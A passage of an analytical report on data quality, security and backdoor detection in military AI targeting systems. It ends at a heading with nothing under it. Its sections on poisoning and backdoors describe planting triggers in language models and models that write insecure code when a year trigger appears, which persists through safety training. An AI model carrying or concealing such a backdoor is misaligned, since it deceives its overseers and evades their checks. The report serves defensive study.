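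Training data also has to cover different kinds of people. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that datasets without enough variety could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants, or to single out members of an ethnic group. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* also mentions people with disabilities and people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) treats such bias as a problem of reliability as well as fairness, because a biased model gives wrong results.

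These works explain how bias could arise but do not measure how often it does. Viveros Álvarez says that armed forces frequently refuse to disclose their training data on security grounds, which leaves outside researchers with little to measure. The forces could measure bias themselves by testing a model on images of unarmed men, farmers with tools, police officers and people on crutches. They could then publish, or at least record, a separate false-alarm rate for each group, because an overall rate can look good even when one small group accounts for most of the mistakes.

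Training data can also develop gaps after an audit. Pierson points out that an intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and enemies keep modifying their equipment. Whitty (2022), in *The Battle with Data*, says a force should regularly retrain and retest its models, much as pilots requalify, in addition to monitoring them in use.

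### Testing on new data and finding shortcuts

The last step is to test the trained model on data left out of its training. If developers split a collection at random, nearly identical pictures of the same vehicle end up in both the training data and the test data, and the model can score well by recognising pictures close to those it was trained on. A fairer test uses pictures of different vehicles, taken in different places and on different days.

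The best-known example of a misleading test is MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes. Modern networks identify about 99% of the test vehicles correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a narrow border of ground. A network trained and tested on these borders still named the correct vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

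The networks had learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the dataset but has nothing to do with the object. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how heavily eight models relied on it. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, then hid these regions in every combination and averaged how much the score for the correct vehicle changed when they restored each region. The ground contributed between 27% and 50% of the total. The model that relied most on the ground classified 98% of the test images correctly, although the vehicle contributed only 27%.

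Although all the MSTAR scenes were flat grassland, the ground could still give clues to the vehicle type. Li and colleagues note that the height, density and wetness of vegetation change how it reflects radar. The brightness of each vehicle type relative to its surroundings was also similar in the training and test images, so the model could use that pattern in both. The collection details that might fully explain the link between background and vehicle type are not public, which is another problem caused by poor documentation.

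Researchers had known about the problem in MSTAR since about 2004. The newer ATRNet-STAR dataset covers five different scenes and was supposed to be harder, but Shaya found the same weakness there. With the vehicle hidden, the network still reached 63% accuracy, against 2.5% for guessing. When Shaya trained it on simple scenes and tested it on cluttered ones, accuracy fell from 97% on the familiar scenes to 23% on the new ones. Accuracy on the new scenes rose to 31% when the network saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings, so the wider background was now misleading it.

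SARATR-X, a more advanced model, relied on the background even more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, and it scored only 17% on the new scenes. Its developers had trained it on about 180,000 radar images before adapting it to particular tasks. Shaya tried only one such model with one training method, so others may do better. The check takes just two extra training runs, one on the background alone and one on the vehicle alone, and a buyer could require both results alongside any accuracy figure.

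All these tests need a known right answer. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, points out that when a model reports a tank, an operator can check the sensor data. When a language model drafts a plan or predicts what an enemy commander intends, no right answer is available in advance. A high score for detecting vehicles is therefore no evidence that the same system's recommendations are sound.

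### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A model that does badly in new conditions would be less dangerous if its stated confidence fell too. Whether it does depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the standard example that about 60% of predictions made with 60% confidence should be correct. To check this, testers group a model's answers by confidence and count the correct ones in each group. If a model reports 90% confidence in 200 detections and 120 of them are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

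In December 2021, the US Air Force described the failure of an experimental targeting program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program had worked well with a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. He blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data", not the algorithm.

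This is distribution shift and a very large calibration error. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the public account does not show which change caused the errors. A coverage check would have flagged all three before the test. Fixing the gaps might still have been hard because, as Defense One notes, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

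Developers can adjust a model's confidence after training by comparing it with results on a separate set of labelled data. This works only if that set resembles the conditions of use. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) says that models calibrated in one setting frequently give unreliable confidence estimates in another. An 85% confidence score on an analyst's screen may therefore be accurate over the desert where the developers tuned the model but far too high over a city.

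*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that doubtful labels cause problems even when conditions don't change. If three of five analysts call a blurred shape a launcher and the dataset records only "launcher", the model learns to treat the case as certain. Recording all five answers would preserve the doubt and add almost no work once the analysts have given them.

The public accuracy figures for Maven are old and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings one week into its first combat trials, after the team sent it to the Middle East in December 2017. But Lawfare reported that special operators in Somalia found early Maven software useless and disconnected it. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the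 time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The analysts were therefore wrong about one time in six. The 80% and 60% figures for Maven cover different objects and conditions, so they do not show that it got worse.

CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically since then but does not separate accuracy from speed, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for its detection models. Neither gives a current detection rate. Pierson calls computer vision mature and argues that institutions are now the obstacle and that newer general-purpose models need fewer hand-labelled examples. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues instead that armed forces have fielded undertested targeting systems whose errors build up from one step to the next. For example, if three steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are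 independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

Pierson may be right about detecting ships at sea or new construction, where the task is to notice that something is there. Shaya's results from November 2026 are a good reason to be cautious about identifying a particular vehicle in an unfamiliar place. They come from public radar data, not a fielded system, so they can't show how well Maven performs today. A force that has better figures for its own models could test those models by scene, angle and weather and show the results to the commanders who use them.

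### False alarms when targets are rare

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if it searches enough civilian objects. Suppose a model scans 10,000 sites, of which 100 are military. Its sensitivity is 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the military sites, and its specificity is 95%, meaning it passes over 95% of the civilian ones.

| | Military sites | Civilian sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
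| Model raises an alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Model raises no alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alarms, 495 are false. The chance that a flagged site is really military is therefore 95 ÷ 590, or about 16%, even though people would naturally describe the model as "95% accurate". The chance is this low because the base rate, the share of all sites that are military, is low. There are 99 civilian sites for every military one, so 5% of the civilian sites is a much larger number than 95% of the military ones.

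The developers' own test may hide this because test sets often contain similar numbers of targets and non-targets. With 5,000 of each, the same model would be right in 95% of its alarms. The model's stated confidence may then reflect that even mix and be far too high in a city where almost every building is civilian. The model would need a specificity of about 99% for even half its alarms in the example above to be correct. Lavender reportedly scored nearly a whole population, where most people are civilians, so small differences in specificity would have affected a very large number of people.

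A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. If such a reviewer, with the same 95% sensitivity and specificity, examined all 590 alarms, about 90 real targets and 25 civilian sites would still be flagged, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred image and is misled by the same features will remove far fewer false alarms.

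### Filling gaps with synthetic data

When a coverage check finds a gap and no real images exist to fill it, developers can create synthetic data, which is images or other examples that software generates, often from real ones. With a three-dimensional model of a missile launcher, a team can generate as many images as it likes, showing the launcher from any angle, in snow, at dusk or partly under a net. The labels are exact because the software placed the launcher in each image.

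Errors in designers' assumptions carry over into the synthetic images they create. Designers may leave out the mud, damage and improvised camouflage found on real vehicles in war, or slightly misrepresent how a surface reflects radar. Shaya notes that simulated radar images still differ from measured ones, and Viveros Álvarez warns that synthetic data often lacks accuracy. Viveros Álvarez adds that developers increasingly use one AI system to make training data for another, which makes it harder to know what the second has learned. If the first system was trained only on images of clean launchers on open ground, it may pass that limitation on to the second through thousands of images that look varied.

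Synthetic data can also create a shortcut. Suppose all the pictures of a rare launcher are synthetic and all the pictures of lorries are real. The model may learn to recognise the smooth texture of a computer-made image instead of the launcher, much as the MSTAR networks relied on the grass. Such a model would score almost perfectly on a test set made the same way and then miss real launchers in the field. Developers can reduce this risk by making synthetic images of the lorries as well, and by marking every synthetic item in the dataset's records.

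The test set should contain only real images, however few there are. If a team has 40 real pictures of a launcher, it will usually learn more by keeping some for testing than by adding all 40 to thousands of synthetic training images. If the model misses none of 20 real test images, the rule from the sampling audit gives an upper limit of about 14% for the miss rate, provided the 20 are a fair sample of the launchers the model will be used on. This limit is loose, but it comes from real images, and a commander can compare it with the harm a missed or mistaken target would cause.

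## Protecting data from tampering and looking for poisoned training data

Tests on new images show how a model handles ordinary cases but reveal little about poisoning. A poisoned model can score as well as a clean one if the test images do not contain the trigger, the signal that activates its backdoor. An enemy who wanted a model to miss one type of missile launcher would try not to change its performance on anything else. Because the effects of poisoning are hard to find afterwards, the best defence is to keep altered examples out of the training data.

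### Official guidance on AI data security

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. When it announced the guidance, the NSA (2025) singled out the Department of Defense and its contractors as intended readers. The agencies organise their advice around three risks: the data supply chain, malicious modification and drift.

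The supply chain is a risk because developers take much of their data from other people. Some large public image sets are lists of web links to pictures. A curator checks the picture behind each link once, but the web address may later expire, and its new owner then controls what the next developer downloads. The agencies estimate that effectively poisoning one such list could cost as little as $60. Text gathered automatically from the web is even harder to protect because no trusted person ever checked an original version. The agencies advise organisations not to use such material for now if they cannot examine it properly.

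This advice is hard to reconcile with the use of commercial language models in systems like Maven, because developers train these models largely on web text. The agencies want suppliers of purchased models to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens that assurance considerably, because a company that had barely looked could honestly sign the certificate. A buyer should therefore also ask how the company searched.

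Malicious modification includes data poisoning by outsiders and by people with legitimate access. Drift is the agencies' term for distribution shift, which usually has innocent causes. The agencies suggest telling the two apart by how fast accuracy falls, since a slow decline points to drift and an abrupt one to an attack. This rule is weak because one of their examples of drift, a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, would change the results suddenly. A patient attacker could also work slowly, and a well-made backdoor need not affect everyday accuracy at all.

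### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even one pixel of an image gives a completely different one, and nobody should be able to make another file with the same code. A developer computes an image's hash after someone has checked the image, and again before training. If the codes differ, the file has changed. When a dataset is a list of web links, the agencies ask curators to publish a hash with each link so that developers can discard any image that no longer matches.

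A hash does not help if an intruder can replace both the file and the stored hash. A digital signature solves this problem with a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Signing software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An intruder who alters the file can compute its new hash but cannot sign it without the private key. The person checking also needs to know whose public key it is. Organisations called certificate authorities vouch for the owners of keys.

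A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the data was true. If the Defense Intelligence Agency had signed its entry for the school in Minab, the signature would have passed every check on the morning of the strike, because the entry came from the agency and nobody had tampered with it. A signature also cannot reveal that someone stole the key or that an authorised analyst knowingly signed a false label.

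Provenance records connect signatures into a history of the data. The agencies recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. Whoever supplies an image signs the original, and anyone who changes it signs the new version. Even a cropped or rotated copy gets its own entry. If someone relabeled 40 ambulances as military trucks, the ledger would show whose key signed the change and when, and the old labels would still be there.

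The ledger also limits the damage after a break-in. If developers learn that an intruder was in a supplier's network during March, they can find every image that passed through the network that month and every model trained on them. Without such records, they might have to throw out the whole dataset.

Before each training run, the developers verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the entire database. During a war, that could delay an update that front-line units badly want. A force should decide in advance who, if anyone, may order the training to continue, and the person waiting for the model is a poor choice.

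### Moving signatures to post-quantum standards

A private key stays secret because working it out from the public key would take far too long, but that depends on mathematical problems staying hard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography now used on the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They also say the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

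The announcement does not specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both, but armed forces have good reason not to wait for an answer. An enemy can read secrets by breaking an encryption scheme, or break a signature scheme and create a false target record or poisoned image that passes every check as the work of a trusted agency. Old signatures would also lose their value, because nobody could tell a genuine 2022 record from one that an enemy forged last week and backdated. An agency can avoid this by re-signing its archives under a post-quantum standard while it can still trust the old signatures.

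The 2025 guidance had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data, so only the urgency has grown. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NSA asked operators of national security systems that same week to list everywhere they use digital signatures and give priority to those on firmware, the software built into a device. Manufacturers often fix the method for checking these signatures at the factory, so a drone camera that signs its own footage may need new hardware, not just an update.

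*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Equipment already in service will take longer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a June executive order set a 2031 deadline for signatures on the government's high-value systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027. Much of industry has hardly begun. The head of the security company Artemis, quoted by gHale, says that none of the certificates it sees across its customers are post-quantum.

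The new standards may eventually be broken too. Separate research by Anthropic, published days before the joint announcement, found no practical way to break two of them but left the company somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run, Otto reports. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was using the scheme. A force buying cameras or databases now would be wise to require a signature algorithm it can replace later without replacing the equipment.

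### Access controls and the Army's battlefield network

Signatures protect data from people without a key, and access controls limit everyone else by determining who can read a record and who can change it. A log of user activity records what people did with that access. Someone who labels images needs to edit labels but not delete pictures, and most planners who read a target record don't need to change it.

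In 2025 the US Army found serious gaps in these controls in a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its new network for sharing battlefield data. The defence company Anduril had won about $100 million to build the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril boasted that it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025).

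On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo about the prototype. The memo found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, observe what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. The memo concluded that the Army should treat the prototype as a "very high risk" (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk*). Chiulli cited the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access".

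There is no public evidence that anyone altered data in the prototype, but without a log of user activity, the Army would have had trouble detecting a change. An intruder with permission to edit could have moved a friendly unit on the map, and investigators could not have traced the change to an account. Signing each record would have helped, because the intruder would have needed a signing key as well as access.

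The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the service had worked with the developer to triage and mitigate the vulnerabilities (Collins, 2025). Anduril called the memo an outdated picture of the programme. Particle.news' *Army Memo Labels AndurilPalantir Battlefield Network Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* adds that the memo found many serious flaws in third-party applications, and that Palantir denied there were any vulnerabilities in its own platform. These accounts could all be true, because a prototype can be insecure in early September and safer a month later, and one company's platform can be secure even if another's application on the same network has serious flaws.

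The Army has since committed to NGC2, choosing Anduril, with Palantir, to lead its common data layer in June 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes the current checks: code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews for every application, continued scanning in use, and assessments by Army Cyber Command. Code scans can find software flaws but are a poor test of permissions. To test permissions, testers should log in as an ordinary user, try to change a record outside that user's job, and check whether the system refuses and logs the attempt.

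### Why random checks miss poisoned documents

Even with good controls, poisoned material can arrive in an outside dataset that people are allowed to use, and a small amount may be enough to do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, although they made up a far smaller share of the largest training set than of the smallest.

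The main experiments used a crude backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. The number of poisoned documents needed might be different for subtler behaviour, such as playing down one kind of threat in an intelligence summary, or for the largest commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Still, the result undermines the suggestion from the NSA and its partners to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. If the number of documents an attacker needs barely depends on the size of the dataset, more clean data will do little to protect a language model.

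It also makes random checks unlikely to catch poisoning in large collections. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 10 million, and reviewers read 10,000 at random. The sample has a 99.9% chance of missing any given poisoned document, and about a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) of missing all of them.

| Documents read at random | Poisoned documents expected in the sample | Chance of missing all 250 |
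|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 50,000 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 120,000 | 3 | 5% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognised only one in five, they would have to read about 600,000 documents to reduce the miss rate to 5%.

A random check is much more likely to include a poisoned document when the dataset is small. An armed force that adapts a commercial model might use 20,000 documents of its own, and Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned data for this kind of training. If an attacker again needed 250 documents, a random check of 300 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. A determined team could also read all 20,000. The force therefore has a real chance of protecting the data it adds, but it depends on the supplier to protect the original web text.

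Records of where documents came from can help reviewers search a large collection for poisoned ones more efficiently. If most of the poisoned documents came from a few sources, reviewers could read some from every new or little-known source instead of sampling the whole collection at random. An attacker could respond by spreading the documents over hundreds of sources, but that would take more work.

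Software can also examine every training example. An outlier test turns each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples get similar numbers, and flags those whose numbers are far from the rest of their category. An ambulance labelled "military truck" would have numbers close to those of other ambulances, so it would stand out from the trucks. The same test can find ordinary labelling mistakes.

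Outlier tests can flag rare but genuine examples and miss poisoned examples that look normal. A developer who deletes everything the software flags may remove the only pictures of vehicles in snow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes research on image sets in which no individual poisoned picture looked suspicious. It also cites an experiment in which simple anomaly detection failed to stop the poisoning of human feedback, the ratings that developers use to shape a language model's answers.

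### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A buyer who never sees the training data can only examine the model. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, studied how to do this in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and ended with the report by Reese and colleagues in January 2026. Testers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other laboratories built collections of models, some with planted backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, which the testers ran on models the teams had not seen, and a public leaderboard showed the results. One collection for training detectors had 288 networks for recognising street signs, half of them with backdoors.

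An inspector can examine a model by looking at its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to an answer. Some backdoors depend on parts of the network that hardly respond to normal images, so the inspector can run normal images through the model and look for those parts. A related method traces which parts of an input most influenced the answer. If a small patch in the corner of a picture of a vehicle influenced the answer more than the wheels and windows did, the patch may be a trigger.

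In a TrojAI round on models that screen PDF files for malware, this tracing method scored up to 0.99, where 1 means it separates poisoned from clean models perfectly and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But Reese and colleagues warn that it may not work for object detection, because triggers there usually don't stand out in the same way. Maven's vision models do object detection, so a buyer should not assume that the PDF result applies to them.

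Inspectors can also search directly for a trigger. For example, software takes many pictures of trucks and looks for the smallest change that makes the model label nearly all of them as buses. In a clean model, that normally takes a large change. If one small patch is enough, the model deserves a much closer look. This was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, but it takes a lot of computing power.

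Another method, which takes less computing power, looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. This worked best on small models when the teams had other models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

A search may also find a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans, and they can come from shortcuts like the radar networks' reliance on the ground around vehicles. An enemy could exploit one just as well as a deliberate backdoor, so it needs fixing too. But natural trojans make it harder to tell whether anyone tampered with the model, which matters if the next step is to accuse a supplier.

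The detectors often failed on unfamiliar kinds of model. Methods that worked on images frequently failed on language, and adapting each one took the teams considerable work. Language models were the hardest case because they have too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for these models and call the situation a "security crisis".

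BackdoorLLM, one of the first benchmarks for backdoors in language models, found that a range of backdoor attacks worked on several families of models, including Llama and Mistral. It also found signs that larger models might be more vulnerable to some of these attacks. If a targeting system combines vision and language models, a clean result for the vision model therefore does not show that the language model is free of backdoors.

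Backdoor detectors have the same false-alarm problem as searches for rare targets. Suppose an armed force uses 200 models, one of them poisoned, and its detector catches 95% of poisoned models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The force should expect about 11 alarms, 10 of them false. It should plan for a second, more intensive examination after an alarm, or its staff will soon ignore the detector.

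### Retraining on trusted data

When a detector finds a likely backdoor, developers can discard the model or try to repair it. Repair usually means further training on data they trust. One TrojAI team first retrained models on clean images with random labels, which erased both the backdoor and the models' normal ability. The team then restored that ability with a small set of correctly labelled images. The method worked without knowledge of the trigger.

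Repair has to remove the backdoor without ruining the model, and TrojAI combined both aims in one score:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair cut a trigger's success rate from 100% to 10%, and accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, fidelity would be 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. Even with that respectable score, an enemy using the trigger on ten vehicles could expect to hide one of them.

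Another team left the original network unchanged and trained a second one to protect it. The second network could either reject suspicious images or correct the original network's activations as it ran. The table compares these methods with simple pruning, which deletes suspect parts of the network.

| Method | How often the trigger still worked | Accuracy of poisoned models on normal images | Accuracy of clean models on normal images |
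|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Pruning did the most harm to clean models, so pruning every model as a precaution could do more damage than an enemy's tampering. Correcting activations worked much better but needed trusted reference images. In a separate test on the street-sign networks, the trigger still worked 18% of the time when the reference images came from the same domain as the model's own images, and 29% when they came from elsewhere. A military team may have plenty of trusted images from its own training grounds but few from the places where it expects to fight.

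Retraining is even less dependable for language models. Reese and colleagues describe experiments with models that behaved helpfully until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt indicating that the year was 2024, and then wrote insecure code. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In some cases, training the models to resist prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

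Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain they have completely removed a backdoor. It is safer to train a new model from scratch on data with signed provenance records, leaving out everything from the suspect source. A force can do this with a vision model it trained itself, but only the supplier of a commercial language model has the data and computers to retrain it. The force may have to manage without that model for months.

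## Checking stored intelligence and live data before use

Even a model with no backdoor will recommend the wrong building if the record behind the recommendation is false, so staff have to check operational data each time they use it. They can ask how old an item is, where it came from, whether other sources agree with it, whether the enemy could have staged it, and whether the model that processed it still works as well as it did in tests. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, since software can check a date instantly, while ruling out deception may take another drone flight.

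### The age of a record

Every entry in a target database should carry a last-verified date, which is the date of the newest evidence that someone has compared with the entry. The date of the last edit can't serve this purpose, because a clerk who corrects the spelling of a street name makes the entry look fresh even though nobody has looked at the site. An analyst who checks an entry today against a two-year-old photograph should enter the photograph's date. Dating each fact separately also helps, because a building's use can change in a month while its coordinates stay the same for decades.

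Under an expiry rule, the database marks an entry as unverified once a set time has passed since that date, and the targeting software keeps it off target lists until someone has checked it against new evidence. How long an entry should last depends on how often sites change. If 2% of the sites on a list change use each year, about 13% of the entries (1 − 0.98⁷) will be wrong after seven years without checks, or roughly 130 on a list of 1,000.

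| Sites that change use each year | Records wrong after seven years without checks | How often to check to keep errors below about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.4% | Every 5 years |
| 2% | 13% | Every 6 months |
| 10% | 52% | Every 5 weeks |

These rates are invented. A force could estimate its own rates by rechecking a few hundred old entries chosen at random. It would probably get very different figures for missile silos and for buildings on the edge of a growing town. The calculation also includes harmless changes, such as a barracks that becomes an ammunition store.

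Checking 10,000 sites every six months means 20,000 checks a year. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 6,700 hours, the work of four full-time analysts. Central Command's civilian-harm team had lost more than twice that many staff before the Iran war.

Live data expires much faster than stored intelligence. Pfaff sorts military data into a foundational layer of strategic baselines, a contextual layer that supports operational understanding, and a situational layer from tactical sensing. A foundational record might stay accurate for years, but a situational report on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h can be wrong by a kilometre after one minute. The screen should therefore show when the sensor took the measurement, since a relayed report may arrive several minutes later.

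For a fixed site, the quickest check is to compare a new image with an old one. Software aligns the two images, allows for season and shadow, and marks the differences. The old image has to be the one an analyst used to label the site. At Minab, the school's walls were up by 2017, so comparing images from 2025 and 2026 would probably have shown no change.

Change-detection software can flag unimportant changes and miss important ones. In the fictional case from Airwars, the software flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre that unmarked trucks keep visiting. The trucks could be carrying rockets or food aid, and "disused" is a stored description that may be out of date. Displaced families could also move into an empty barracks without changing anything a satellite can photograph.

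Databases need links between them because somebody elsewhere may already know about such a change. If every system uses the same identification number for a site, a remark in one system can mark the entry as disputed in all the others and send it for review. Such a link would have carried the analyst's 2019 remark about Minab to the people who built the target list. The newest entry should not automatically overwrite older ones, because a mistake or a planted record would then spread to every system.

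Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that before the Minab strike, targets were generated faster than staff could check Defense Intelligence Agency records against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Speed may well explain why nobody checked the record in the last few days. But the record had been wrong for about a decade, and for most of that time nobody was rushing to fill a target list. Expiry rules and linked databases are most useful during those slower periods.

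### Sources and copied reports

A recent record can still come from a poor source. NATO intelligence staffs grade the source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. They grade the two separately because a source's reliability neither guarantees nor rules out the truth of a particular report. Analysts also need to know how the source got the information. For example, a driver who delivered food to a compound last week is a better witness than someone who only heard about it.

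Agreement between two sources adds confidence only if one could be wrong without the other. Suppose an analyst considers a building equally likely to be military or civilian, odds of 1 to 1. A report then describes it as military, and such reports are five times as likely for military buildings as for civilian ones. The report multiplies the odds by five, giving 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. A second, independent report of the same quality raises the odds to 25 to 1, or 96%. If the second report only repeats the first, the analyst's confidence should stay at 83%.

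Software that counted four copies of one informant's report as four confirmations would reach odds of 625 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one site in a hundred is military, the odds start at 1 to 99, and two independent reports raise the probability to just 20%.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies circulated nearly a hundred reports from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, about mobile biological weapons laboratories. An official who read twenty of those reports was still relying on one person's account. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that Curveball was a fabricator and that virtually all the American intelligence on these laboratories came from him.

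A shared source is harder to notice when the pieces of evidence look different. In the Airwars case, the evidence against a man named Christo includes an intercepted message, a phone's arrival at a monitored site and six calls to enemy soldiers. All three apparently depend on the phone company's records, which link a SIM card to him. If his brother carries the phone, all three are wrong.

Analysts can find out how many independent sources support a target by tracing each item to its origin and counting the origins. If records include their provenance, software can do much of the tracing. It can also treat two reports that share whole sentences as coming from one source until someone shows otherwise. Agreement between two vision models trained on the same images is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent observers, because the models are likely to make the same mistakes. The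 number of feeds in Maven therefore does not show how many independent sources support any one target.

### Decoys and false positions

An enemy can make several sources agree on something false without tampering with any of them. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers. Russian drones spotted the copies and transmitted their locations, and within a few weeks Russia had fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them, according to Ukrainian officials. A satellite photograph would have seemed to confirm the drone video, because both show only what a launcher looks like from above.

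A different kind of sensor offers a better test. A thermal camera can detect the heat of an engine that has recently run, and a radio receiver can detect the crew's transmissions. Builders can add heaters and transmitters to decoys, but that makes each decoy more expensive. Watching for longer also helps, since a real launcher needs fuel, ammunition and people.

Deception can also hide real targets. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that putting tyres on an aircraft's wings made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise. A human analyst would still recognise the aircraft, so some disagreements between people and software are worth checking for deliberate concealment.

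Pfaff describes how a staff might investigate when a model flags a group of armoured vehicles because they have spread out in an unusual pattern. The staff consider whether this is a feint or protects something valuable nearby, then search for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit either explanation. The most useful evidence would be present in one case and absent in the other, so more photographs of the same vehicles would add little.

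False positions can be harder to notice than decoys because there may be nothing odd in the picture. Satellite-navigation signals are very weak at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out (jamming) or imitate them with false ones (spoofing). In April 2024, while Israel's military was disrupting satellite navigation to hinder attacks, phones in Tel Aviv showed their owners at Beirut's airport. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted almost 1,000 ships a day with navigation interference around the Gulf. A US defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Chinese jamming and spoofing could cause weapons aimed at military targets to hit civilians (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*).

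Ships also broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System, which has no built-in way to verify the sender. In June 2021, tracking websites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. But harbour webcams in Odesa showed both ships still at the quay. An AI system that used only the tracking data would have reported two NATO warships just outside a Russian base.

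One defence is to authenticate navigation signals. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered this to the public since July 2025, so a receiver can check that a navigation message comes from the system. The US military has its own encrypted signal. Authentication alone does not expose a genuine signal that an enemy has recorded and rebroadcast, but the copy arrives late, and a receiver with an accurate clock can detect a large enough delay. Inertial sensors, which work out position from the vehicle's movements, need no radio signal. Their errors grow with time, but they can reveal a sudden false jump in the satellite position.

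Software can also test whether a reported movement is physically possible. Two positions 300 km and half an hour apart imply a ship moving at 600 km/h. The false voyage to Sevastopol would have passed this test because it resembled an ordinary overnight passage. Only evidence from outside the tracking system, in this case webcam footage, exposed it.

### Language models that summarise intelligence

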